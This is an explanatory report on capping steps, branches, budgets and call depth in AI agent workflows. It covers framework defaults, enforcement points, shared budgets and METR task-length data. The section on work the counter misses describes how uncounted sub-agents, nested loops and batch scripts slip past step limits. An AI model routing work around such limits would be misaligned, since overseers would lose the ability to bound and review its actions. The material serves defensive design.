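# Limiting the number of steps and branches in AI agent workflows

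## What counts as a step, a branch and a limit

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, calls software tools to carry them out, and uses the results to choose what to do next. The tools might search the web, edit a file or make a payment. A sizeable task takes many such rounds, and the agent may take different routes or hand parts of the work to other agents. Some developers limit this by inspecting the arrangement of steps before anything runs, or by having the software stop a run that goes on too long. "Pipeline complexity validation" is a descriptive name for the practice, not an established standard, and even basic words like "turn" mean different things in different products.

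There are three reasons to limit steps and branches. Each step is another chance for something to go wrong, each step or branch gives a human reviewer more to follow, and an agent that does not stop keeps spending money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an incident from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. The system had no stop condition or budget, and the loop went unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. This anecdote is second-hand and does not show how common such loops are.

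### The loop

The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives a small example. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file. The software sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call to run the tests, and the software runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then calls tools to read two files. After receiving their contents, it calls tools to make an edit and rerun the tests, which now pass. Finally, it replies in plain text. The loop ends because this reply contains no tool call.

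Anthropic counts four turns in the test-fixing run, which contains five tool calls because two of the turns had two each. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final reply, which would make the run one turn. He adds that a single turn of this sort can hold hundreds of tool calls. In *Running agents*, the guide to its agent kit, OpenAI uses the word both ways. The max_turns setting caps the passes through the loop, but OpenAI also describes a whole run as "one application-level turn". An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation counted only turns with tool calls towards the cap, while the later version also counts the closing text reply, so a cap of three that was enough for the test-fixing run under the old wording ends it without a final answer under the new one.

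The most useful common unit is the step, which is one model call and the tool call it triggers. When a source counts something else, any number quoted from it has to include the unit.

### Fixed and improvised workflows

A workflow is the arrangement of steps, branches and loops that an agent or a group of agents follows. A developer can fix it in advance, or the model can decide it during the run. The distinction goes back at least to Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024), which reserves "workflow" for systems with "predefined code paths" and "agent" for systems whose model directs its own process. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 works, uses "workflow" for both and distinguishes them by when the structure is settled. This report uses the broader sense because limits apply to both kinds.

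A shop might handle refund requests with a workflow in which one part reads the request, another looks up the order, and a third routes the case to one of three actions: refund, refuse, or ask a person. The last part sends a reply. Drawn as a graph, this workflow has 7 nodes (the parts) and 8 edges (the arrows between them). One edge runs from reading to lookup, one from lookup to routing, three from routing to the actions, and three from the actions to the reply. A request can take 3 paths, each 5 steps long if every node counts as one step. The routing node is a branch, a point where the workflow continues in one of several ways.

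A language model may well make the routing decision, but the workflow is still fixed because the model can only pick among the three edges the developer drew. In an improvised version, the model would receive the request, tools for looking up orders, making payments and writing messages, and an instruction to resolve the request. It might take the same five steps, but it might also look up the order twice, ask the customer for a photograph before refunding, or refund without looking anything up.

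Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that letting the model control the workflow is a mistake wherever the structure is known beforehand. Ordinary code can loop through eight web pages and fetch each one once, whereas a model that chooses the next page each time may fetch one twice, skip another or stop early. A better model will make these errors less often, but each choice is still sampled from a probability distribution, so errors add up over a long enough run. They concede that model control may still suit open-ended exploration. Their evidence is an agent that scored 86.8% within 15 steps on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, against 72.1% for the same underlying model with an allowance of 100 steps. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the lower figure comes from a public leaderboard and not a matched experiment, so other differences between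 the two agents could account for some of the gap. The 100 steps were also the maximum allowed, not the number taken.

### The quantities that can have a limit

Ye and Tan list tokens, calls to outside services, iterations, web searches, computing time and money, along with a maximum duration. The list should also include three structural quantities (call depth, the number of parallel branches and the number of passes through any one loop) and the changes a run makes to outside systems. A cap on steps does not control most of these, because the quantities do not always rise together.

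Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. The software sends the model the whole history again at every step, so the total number of tokens sent grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. A run of 5 steps then sends 15,000 tokens in all (1,000, then 2,000, and so on). A run of 13 steps sends 91,000, about six times as many tokens for 2.6 times as many steps. Bolin acknowledges that the data his agent sends grows quadratically. Running the model takes more resources than sending the data, but those resources grow roughly linearly if the system reuses earlier computation for the unchanged part of the history.

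A step count can also miss parallel branches. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for representing workflows as graphs, measures the length of a run in "super-steps" and caps their number. Nodes that run at the same time share one super-step, so starting three hundred workers in parallel uses no more of the allowance than starting three. The developer can also leave the number of workers open until the run produces the list of items to work on.

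Call depth is the number of agents or workflows in an unbroken chain of calls. If an agent limited to ten steps can start a sub-agent at each step, and each sub-agent has ten steps of its own, the sub-agents can take a hundred further steps in total. Another level of sub-agents can add up to a thousand more. To prevent this, Ye and Tan propose a conservation rule, under which any budget an agent gives its sub-agents is deducted from its own.

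A spending cap is hard to enforce exactly. Anthropic's software checks spending against the cap only after a model response arrives, because the price depends on the tokens used. A run can exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus the cost of any work its sub-agents do before they stop.

Changes to outside systems may matter most, and counting steps doesn't measure them. When a LangGraph node resumes after an interruption, it restarts from its beginning. If a refund node is interrupted after paying the customer, it will pay again when it resumes unless the developer has guarded against this, so a single node in the workflow diagram can issue two refunds.

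### Counting the refund workflow

For the shape of a workflow, a common measure comes from software engineering. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, wanted a better test of when a program module had grown too big than the number of its lines. Fifty lines with 25 consecutive if-then statements, he pointed out, can allow 33.5 million different paths, because each statement doubles the number. Counting all the paths was impractical too, since any backward jump makes their number potentially infinite. He settled on independent paths, a basic set that in combination generates all the others. The size of that set is the cyclomatic complexity:

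v = e − n + 2p

Here e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate graphs. For a single connected graph the formula is e − n + 2, which gives 8 − 7 + 2 = 3 for the refund workflow.

To let the customer object to the reply, the developer adds an edge from the reply back to the order lookup and allows up to three passes in total. Complexity rises to 4, since a new edge always adds one. A request that ends after one pass still has 3 possible paths, one that takes two passes has 3 × 3 = 9, and one that takes three has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, for a total of 39. The longest run now has 13 steps, one to read the request and four in each of the three passes.

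| Workflow | Cyclomatic complexity | Possible paths | Longest run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund workflow | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| With the loop, up to three passes | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| With the loop, up to ten passes | 4 | 88,572 | 41 |
| Thirteen steps in a row, no branches | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Refund workflow with twenty actions instead of three | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Each column ranks these workflows differently, and which column matters depends on the concern. The risk of accumulated errors grows with the number of steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong and no mistake could be repaired, a 5-step run would succeed about 95% of the time and a 13-step run about 88%, whether or not the 13 steps included a branch. The assumption of no repair is strong, since an agent may re-run tests after an edit to catch its own mistakes. Someone approving the design in advance has to consider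 all 39 paths. Eight of them pay the customer more than once, and a set of four test runs that meets McCabe's minimum could miss all eight. Allowing only one refund per request would remove those eight paths without changing the loop. Someone reading the record of a finished run has only one path to follow, at most 13 steps long.

The workflow with twenty actions has the highest complexity in the table but is probably among the easiest to understand. McCabe ran into the same problem. He had programmers limit their modules to a complexity of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", but exempted long lists of alternatives. In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, Shepperd went further and argued that for a large class of software the measure is no more than a proxy for lines of code.

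Agents add difficulties that McCabe's programs did not have. If the three refund actions ran in parallel, the graph would look the same and its complexity would still be 3, but every customer would receive a refund, a refusal and a referral to a person. McCabe's measure also doesn't capture how deeply calls to sub-agents are nested. It adds up the complexities of separate graphs, so the total is the same whether one agent calls two others directly or calls one that then calls the other.

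Newer measures also have problems. In *Flow*, Niu, Song and colleagues (2025) have a model draft several workflows for a task. Their software picks the one with the most parallel work and breaks ties by the lowest "dependency complexity", the standard deviation of the number of connections per subtask. To show why parallelism alone is not enough, they compare two workflows in which subtask C waits for A and B. In the first, D waits only for C, which makes three connections in total. In the second, D waits for A, B and C, which makes five. Both workflows take three rounds, and Niu and colleagues call the first one simpler. But their formula scores the first as more complex, at 0.87 against 0.5, because a standard deviation measures how uneven the connections are, not how many there are.

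### Checking beforehand and stopping midway

A pre-run check inspects a workflow's structure before any of it executes. A simple example is the rule in UiPath's *Test Case/Workflow Too Complex*, which counts the activities in a file. Ema's *Workflow Validation*, from the documentation of a commercial agent builder, describes a much stricter check, which rejects any workflow that contains a cycle and lists every possible path to confirm that each produces the required outputs. It could check the three paths of the original refund workflow, but it would reject the looped version.

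To enforce a limit during the run, the software keeps a count and stops the run when the count reaches the maximum. LangGraph both checks the graph for faults such as orphaned nodes when the developer compiles it and stops a run that exceeds the maximum number of super-steps.

What can be checked before a run depends on when the workflow's structure is set. If a developer fixes the workflow, one check can cover every future run. If a model drafts a workflow for each task before starting, as in Flow, the software can check the draft, but it has to check again each time the model revises the plan midway. If the model picks every action only after seeing the last result, only the loop itself can be checked in advance. That loop has three nodes (model call, tool call, final answer) and three edges, so its cyclomatic complexity is 2. This measure doesn't reflect what the agent is allowed to do,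 so an agent with free use of the shop's bank account scores lower than the fixed refund workflow.

Only a limit enforced during an improvised run can bound its length. A pre-run check can still confirm that such a limit exists and which tools the agent may use. For open-ended tasks, Qi and colleagues propose that the program control the loop and its maximum number of steps, while the model determines what happens within each step.

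The drawback is that a cap can stop a run at any point. A cap of two turns would halt Anthropic's test-fixing agent after it had read the files but before it had edited them. With a cap of four steps, the refund workflow would pay the customer but never send the reply. When a run reaches the cap, Anthropic's kit returns an error in place of a final answer, and OpenAI's raises an error unless the developer has supplied a fallback message. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises developers to track the number of iterations for each class of task. A rise in that number typically comes before slower or costlier service, and developers can also use the figures to find complex tasks that hit the cap before finishing.

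## The limits that agent frameworks and workflow tools ship with

Several agent frameworks set a step limit by default, so a run can hit a cap that nobody on the project chose. The JavaScript version of LangGraph defaults to 25 super-steps, according to LangChain. OpenAI explains the max_turns setting of its agent kit without giving a default, but Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the kit's documentation from November 2025, lists a default of 10 turns for version 0.6.0.

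Tools for building business workflows tend to limit other quantities. Blink's agent builder allows at most five agents in one chain of calls, according to *Limitations* in its documentation. Bubble, a tool for building web applications, by default lets one workflow schedule another to a depth of 10, according to its *infinite recursion protection*. The UiPath rule that counts the activities in a file before anything runs has a default limit of 30.

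| Product | Default | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's LangGraph (JavaScript) | 25 | Super-steps in a run | Raises an error |
| OpenAI's agent kit, version 0.6.0 | 10 | Passes through the loop | Raises an error, or returns a fallback answer if the developer wrote one |
| Blink | 5 | Agents in a chain of calls | Halts the run and raises an error |
| Bubble | 10 | Depth of workflows that schedule one another | Ends the chain |
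| UiPath | 30 | Activities in one file | Applies the action the developer configured, before any run |

When UiPath's rule runs inside a process, it checks only the test cases, so the other workflow files there can be any length. It also counts activities as they appear in the file, so an activity inside a loop counts once no matter how often it repeats.

### Converting the numbers

The defaults for LangGraph and OpenAI's kit allow runs of about the same length, though the numbers look far apart. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked why an agent with a limit of 50 had finished normally after 17 model calls and 60 tool calls. Another user, pawel-twardziak, answered from the source code that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many tools run at once in that round. The 60 tool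 calls came in about 16 rounds. The reply is not official documentation, but it fits LangChain's own account of how parallel nodes share a super-step.

The reply also gives a formula. In the simplest case, a run with N model calls takes

1 + N + (N − 1) = 2N super-steps

The first 1 counts entry into the graph, and the last term is N − 1 because no tools run after the final answer. The run with 17 model calls therefore took about 34 super-steps. The default limit of 25 super-steps allows 12 model calls, compared with 10 in OpenAI's kit.

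The conversion changes when a developer adds "middleware", extra code that runs at set points in the loop. A check before every model call adds one super-step, and a check after it adds another. With one of each, a run with N model calls takes 4N super-steps, so the default allows only 6 model calls. Two harmless additions, such as a filter for private data and a log entry, would halve the permitted length of a run even if the limit stayed the same.

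*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants improve by reusing what they stored in earlier sessions. It kept each assistant's own loop and reported the limits at which the loop stopped. Hermes had a limit of 50 iterations, nanobot 30 iterations, and ZeroClaw a recursion limit of 100, each with a timeout of 300 seconds. Agent-Zero had only a timeout, of 1,200 seconds. The benchmark's code set some of these values, so they are not all shipped defaults. ZeroClaw uses a LangGraph loop. If that loop has the usual two nodes, the same conversion shows that its limit of 100 allows about 50 model calls, as many as Hermes.

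Agent-Zero has a longer timeout because it splits tasks among sub-agents, which multiplies the number of model calls. With a 300-second limit, a fair share of its runs timed out before completing a single task.

None of this documentation supports its limit with evidence about when runs become unreliable. LangChain treats its default of 25 mainly as a way to detect faults. Its *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* explains that runs often reach the limit because of an infinite loop, such as two nodes that lead only to each other. Complex graphs may also reach it naturally, and the page's sample code for them raises the limit to 1,000. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* sets 25 as the lowest value that one of the company's coding tools accepts, because a lower limit would break otherwise valid runs. Narrative's *Max Iterations Exceeded* describes the cap in another product as a safety net against runaway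 loops and a ceiling on cost.

A fixed default also works poorly when tasks vary widely in size. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create*, from the documentation of a small program that coordinates coding agents, describes how the program instead calculates a limit for each task. The program gives more turns to complex tasks and to fast models, which can fit more turns into the same timeout. Developers can override the calculated limit.

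### How the software enforces a limit

The counter is a variable in the program that runs the loop, so the model's output can't change it unless a tool gives the model access to that program.

LangGraph runs every node due in the current super-step and saves their results to the state, the run's working record. It then advances the counter. If the counter has passed the limit and there is more work to do, LangGraph raises an error, but the results of the last super-step are already saved.

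Other programs check the limit at a different point. A graph executor written in Rust, with source code on docs.rs, checks it at the top of the loop, before each super-step. Where the check happens can decide whether a run succeeds. LangChain's *How to control graph recursion limit*, a guide from early 2025, has an example with four nodes, two of which run in parallel, so the graph needs exactly three super-steps. With a limit of 3 it fails, because LangGraph raises the error on reaching step 3. The Rust program would let the same graph finish, assuming its counter starts at zero and goes up by one with each super-step.

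The simplest response to reaching the limit is to raise an error, but this can waste a lot of work. When LangGraph raises one, the function that started the run returns nothing to the caller. If an agent has made 12 model calls for research, the developer gets only an error message unless they arranged to keep the intermediate results.

A forced final answer is friendlier to the user. In OpenAI's example, the user gets a fixed sentence apologising for not finishing within the turn limit and asking for a narrower request, with none of what the agent found. The developer can also keep this sentence out of the conversation history, but then the model has no sign on the next request that the last attempt ended early.

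It is usually better to stop shortly before the limit. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps that nodes can read. When it gets low, the workflow can skip further research and return what it has. For agents, pawel-twardziak recommends separate caps on model calls and tool calls that end the run normally. His example allows 15 model calls and 60 tool calls, with a recursion limit of 200 as a fallback. Fifteen model calls need about 30 super-steps, so a run would reach 200 only if something else had broken.

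Developers can also give the model the step count. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) describes two experiments with coding agents. On ViBench, which tests agents on building web applications, Arya and Jain gave the main agent its step limit and a running count every ten steps. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they gave it neither. They did not compare the two arrangements on the same tasks, so the experiments do not show whether the information helped.

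If the software saves the state after each super-step, a developer can read the saved messages when a run reaches the limit, raise the limit and continue from the last saved point. The workflow must still be compatible with the saved state when the run resumes. LangChain warns against renaming or removing the node that an interrupted run is about to enter, because the software looks up the node by name and fails if it is missing.

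None of the defaults in the table hands the run to a person, but a developer can build this in LangGraph. A node checks how many steps remain and, when few are left, calls a function that interrupts the run. LangGraph saves the state and waits for the person's reply, which becomes the function's return value and can be used to grant more steps, correct the agent's course or end the run. This only works if someone is there to answer. Blink lets a developer extend an agent's timeout from the default of 30 minutes to as much as 14 days, which gives some idea of how long such waits can be.

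### What a cut-off run leaves behind

None of these responses undoes anything. If the agent has already paid a customer or deleted a file, an error message won't reverse it.

Step limits and timeouts can leave a run's record in different states. LangGraph checks its step limit between super-steps, so every node that has started also finishes and the record is complete. A timeout can end the run in the middle of a super-step. Suppose a refund workflow makes three payments in parallel. If the run reaches its step limit afterwards, all three payments have been sent and recorded. If a timeout ends the run midway, two payments may have been sent without being recorded. An identifier on each payment would let the bank reject duplicates when the run resumes.

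A run that stops early often lacks its final output too. A LangChain agent can produce a structured result, such as a set of fixed fields for another program to read, but only after the last model call. A run that stops before then has a full record of messages but no structured result.

How much this matters depends on the task. A half-finished literature search is probably still useful, but a half-finished database conversion may be worse than none because it leaves some records in the old format and some in the new. Arya and Jain graded any coding run that reached its step limit on the files it left, so a half-built application could still earn some marks. Xue and colleagues gave a timed-out run zero and didn't repeat it.

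A developer can reduce the damage by checking the remaining allowance before any action that is hard to reverse. In the refund workflow, paying the customer and sending the reply take two steps. If only one remains, the workflow should hand over the case without paying.

### Work that the counter misses

Every limit so far assumes that the counter registers all the work. The experiments in *Partial Routing* show how far off this can be. Arya and Jain wanted to save money by having an expensive "lead" model hand suitable parts of a coding task to a cheaper "worker" model. The lead could make 300 model calls per task. On ViBench it could also start six workers, each with up to 35 calls of its own. On Terminal-Bench it could start eight, each with up to 120. The workers' calls did not count towards the lead's limit, so the real maximum was

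300 + 6 × 35 = 510 calls on ViBench

300 + 8 × 120 = 1,260 calls on Terminal-Bench

The second figure is more than four times the stated limit. These are maximums, and actual runs were much shorter. In the Terminal-Bench setting with the most delegation, workers made 7,929 model calls over 46 runs, which was 86% of the total. The whole system averaged about 200 calls per run, of which the lead made about 28. The lead's counter would therefore have reached less than a tenth of its limit in an average run, even though the system had made about seven times as many calls as the lead.

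Arya and Jain disclose all this, and it doesn't undermine their results. The lead had 300 steps with or without workers, and no lead reached that limit on the test tasks, so the larger allowance with workers doesn't explain why the lead did better with them.

Each limit also had a sensible fallback. A worker that ran out of steps returned a report to the lead, which had instructions to verify everything it received. Once the lead had used up its hand-offs, it did the remaining work itself.

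A cap on call depth is not enough, because it limits the length of each chain of calls but not the number of chains. In an example from Bubble's documentation, a workflow that schedules another workflow for each item in a list of 1,000 creates 1,000 runs, all at depth 1, so a depth limit of 10 has no effect. Blink's limit of five does stop two agents from calling each other forever. They can take turns calling each other until five agents have started, and the limit halts the chain at the sixth. It doesn't detect repetition, so an agent can also call itself up to the same limit.

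Blink also limits each agent run to 20 "ability executions", where an ability is a workflow that the agent can start. If each of those workflows starts another agent with its own allowance of 20, five levels could hold about 168,000 agents. The run would time out first, because Blink allows each customer 1,600 requests a minute. Even at one request per agent, the run would take about 105 minutes, and the default timeout is 30 minutes. In that case, the rate limit and the timeout contain the run, rather than the limits on depth and executions.

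Nested loops cause the same problem. The task files in PAST-Bench set an outer limit of 25 turns, but the benchmark runs an assistant's entire loop inside one outer turn, so the Hermes assistant could go through 50 iterations while the outer counter rose by one.

An iteration limit may also fail to count retries. Xue and colleagues report that Hermes tried a failing model call up to three times. If the software counts those attempts as one iteration, 50 iterations could involve up to 150 attempts, not counting further retries when a response breaks off partway.

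Scripts are harder to limit, because the extra work may involve no model calls. The agents in the ViBench experiment had a terminal, and a single tool call could run either one command or a whole program. Suppose the shop from the earlier example asks its agent to refund 400 customers who bought a faulty toaster. With a payment tool that handles one customer per step, the agent needs 400 steps and would hit every step limit in the table. If it writes a short script that goes through the list, it can make the same 400 payments in perhaps two or three steps.

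With the script, the model makes a few decisions instead of 400, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake, and a person can review ten lines of code more easily than 400 tool calls. But one mistake in the script, such as refunding the price of the whole order instead of the toaster, affects every customer before anyone can step in. A tight step limit also encourages scripts, which do a lot of work in few steps, so the limit can shift work to where it can't be measured.

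### One budget for the whole tree

The remedy for uncounted sub-agents is a single budget that covers every agent in the run. Ye and Tan's conservation rule, for example, deducts each sub-agent's allowance from the budget of the agent that started it.

If *Partial Routing* had used a shared budget of 300 calls, a lead on ViBench that gave six workers their full 35 calls each would have had 90 left for itself. That might have been enough, since in the ViBench setting with the most delegation, the lead averaged about 84 calls per application and the workers about 26 between them. On Terminal-Bench, eight workers with 120 calls each would have needed 960, so the lead could have given only two of them a full allowance. But workers there used only about 28 calls per hand-off, and the average run of 200 calls would have fitted within the budget, though some longer runs might not have.

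The software can reserve a sub-agent's full allowance of steps at the start and take back whatever it hasn't used at the end. This guarantees each sub-agent its share, but large reservations can block new work while most of the budget is unused. Alternatively, all agents can draw from a common pool one step at a time. This avoids reserving steps that go unused, but one agent stuck in a loop can use up the steps that the others need. Capping how many steps each agent can take from the pool would combine the two approaches.

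If two agents running in parallel read the counter when one step is left, both may go ahead. The software has to check the counter and deduct the step in a single operation, so that the second agent finds it at zero.

A shared budget also needs a suitable unit, and the Terminal-Bench results show why steps may be the wrong one. Workers made 86% of the model calls but accounted for only about 35% of the cost, so a call by the lead cost roughly twelve times as much as a call by a worker. The average cost per task hardly changed, at $1.19 with delegation and $1.17 with the lead working alone. The median time rose from 14 minutes to 69, because the lead had to wait for each worker's report. The delegated runs would therefore have looked extravagant under a step budget but normal under a money budget, and a half-hour deadline would have cut off most of them.

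A shared budget meant to control cost should therefore be set in money or tokens. A step count is more useful as a rough guide to how many chances for error a run contains, though a worker's mistake does less harm if the lead catches it.

Even a shared budget of model calls would miss the toaster script. Only a limit at the payment service would catch it, such as a rule that refuses more than 20 refunds per run without approval. FINOS's *Tool Chain Validation and Sanitization*, part of an AI governance framework for the financial industry, recommends checks at this point, both in the tool manager (the software between the agent and outside services) and at the gateways through which requests reach those services. A script that makes 400 payment requests would then trigger the check 400 times, provided it has no other way to reach the payment service, such as a password it can use directly.

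### A number or an approved sequence

Neither FINOS nor AWS gives a maximum number of steps, although AWS's *AGENTPERF02-BP01 Design efficient reasoning pipelines* is largely about limiting iterations. The AWS document is meant to prevent wasted time and money, while the FINOS document is meant to prevent unauthorised actions.

AWS advises developers to sort tasks into classes by the reasoning they need and to set a cap for each class. A simple lookup should take one or two iterations, while an open-ended investigation needs more. Each cap should be high enough for the hardest tasks in its class, so that only runs that have gone badly wrong reach it. Most runs should end earlier, when there is a sign that more work would not improve the answer. That sign might be a program confirming that the output has the right format, a critique step finding nothing to revise, or the agent's own confidence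 score. The confidence score is probably the least reliable, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may be just as confident.

AWS advises giving retries their own budget of time and tokens. It also advises against repeating a failed call unchanged, since the call will often fail again for the same reason. Instead, the agent should rephrase the request, simplify it, or switch to another tool or a stronger model. When the budget runs out, the agent should give the user a partial answer with the gaps marked, an answer with its uncertainty stated, or a clear statement that it could not finish.

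AWS tells developers to review their caps regularly, loosening those that legitimate tasks keep hitting and tightening those that are "consistently under-utilized". The advice on tightening is hard to apply, because a cap that only runaway loops should reach will look under-used whenever the system is healthy. A team that followed it literally could keep lowering the cap until ordinary tasks hit it. It would be safer to set the cap somewhat above the longest successful runs in each class of task, and to leave it there while those runs stay about the same length.

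The FINOS guidance focuses on which steps a workflow contains and their order. An organisation draws up approved templates for common business processes, and the software checks each chain of tool calls against them. Further rules forbid dangerous combinations, such as gathering data and then taking an action the agent has no authority for. The chain stops at chosen points until a person approves the next action. FINOS also recommends segregation of duties, a long-standing control in finance, so that no single agent can complete a high-risk process alone. For complex workflows, the software should run its checks at every step, not only at the start.

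The longest legitimate run of the looped refund workflow has 13 steps, so an AWS-style cap would have to be at least 13. That cap would allow a run that pays the customer three times, which also fits within 13 steps. A FINOS template that permits one payment per request would block the second payment, and a break point before large refunds would let a person stop even the first. But if the template allows repeated order lookups without limiting their number, an agent could look up the same order indefinitely without breaking a rule, whereas a cap of 13 would stop it after 13 steps.

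Templates also require someone to know the right sequence in advance. That is realistic for refunds and account changes, but much less so for debugging or research, where each step depends on the result of the last. FINOS acknowledges that strict rules will block some legitimate work, that checks slow the agent down, and that large rule sets become difficult to manage. For open-ended tasks, the break points are the most useful part of its guidance. An agent can investigate in any order, under a cap, and still need a person's approval before it sends money or deletes data.

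## METR's task-length data: does every further step add risk?

The simplest argument for limiting steps is a multiplication. If a task needs N steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them succeed with probability

p^N

At p = 0.99 this falls below one half at 69 steps, so an agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps would fail most tasks of that length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the number of steps at which success drops to a chosen rate s:

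N = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with a 0.99 chance of success at each step (p = 0.99) has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, the task can be about 693 steps long at the same odds. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes tasks ten times as long feasible, so the same formula also gives reason for optimism.

The argument assumes that every step is necessary and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. It also assumes that p is the same at every step and that an error at one step doesn't change the odds of an error at another. Real agents break all of these assumptions to some degree.

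N is the number of steps a task needs if nothing goes wrong, whereas a step limit caps the number an agent actually takes. If a task needs 100 steps, stopping the run at 50 guarantees failure. If the formula holds, it is a better reason to give agents shorter tasks than to cut long runs short.

### Length in human time

The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It measures length in human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, though METR relies on estimates for some tasks. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rates. The agent's 50% time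 horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, while a person would build it piece by piece.

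Human hours don't convert into steps at a fixed rate. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), which tested ten open models on 396 tasks, estimated that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The ratio of steps to hours varies even more when work is repetitive, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, refunding 400 toaster buyers one at a time is a very short task, even though it takes 400 steps.

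METR's measurements are now close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the choice of analysis affects the results more as models solve more of the tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR therefore has the least data on the longest tasks, where the effect of length matters most.

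### Ord's half-life and its withdrawal

METR's curve shows that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far, is the same for each minute the task would take a person. This is the p^N argument with human minutes in place of steps.

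Under a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

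People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Ord gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, so the prediction should be 0.4% and the gap is larger than he thought. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

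In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard for agents as well. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1) over the course of a task. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. He found the consistency across models more convincing than the better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

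The direction of the hazard makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the formula gives:

| | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-hour task | 35% | 25% | 6% |
| 80% horizon | 45 minutes | 97 minutes | 170 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 16 seconds | 4 minutes | 36 minutes |

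The bottom row depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that the horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

Whether the hazard rises or falls also affects where to put a step limit. If the hazard is constant, a run that has gone well for 60 steps is as likely to fail at the next step as it was at the first, so no point is better than another for stopping it. If the hazard falls, a limit cuts off runs as they become more dependable. If it rises, shorter stretches of work would be better, each starting fresh from a checked result. All this applies to runs that have not yet gone wrong, and the software often can't tell which those are.

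### Why one curve cannot settle it

METR's data contain different tasks of different lengths, not one task observed as it gets longer. As Ord noted in a 2025 footnote, if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hazard across all tasks appears to fall even though each task's hazard is constant.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. Its average success rate falls to 50% at 2.6 hours. With a constant hazard across all tasks, the rate would fall to 25% at 5.2 hours, but it is 36% because almost all the successes come from the easier tasks. The table gives nearly the same figure, 35%, for a falling hazard at double the horizon, even though this agent's hazard is constant on each task.

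Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, exactly the same log-logistic curve can come from falling, constant or rising hazards within tasks, so measuring the curve more precisely would not show which is right. If the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, only a rising hazard fits, at least in Zhao's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, is almost on the boundary.

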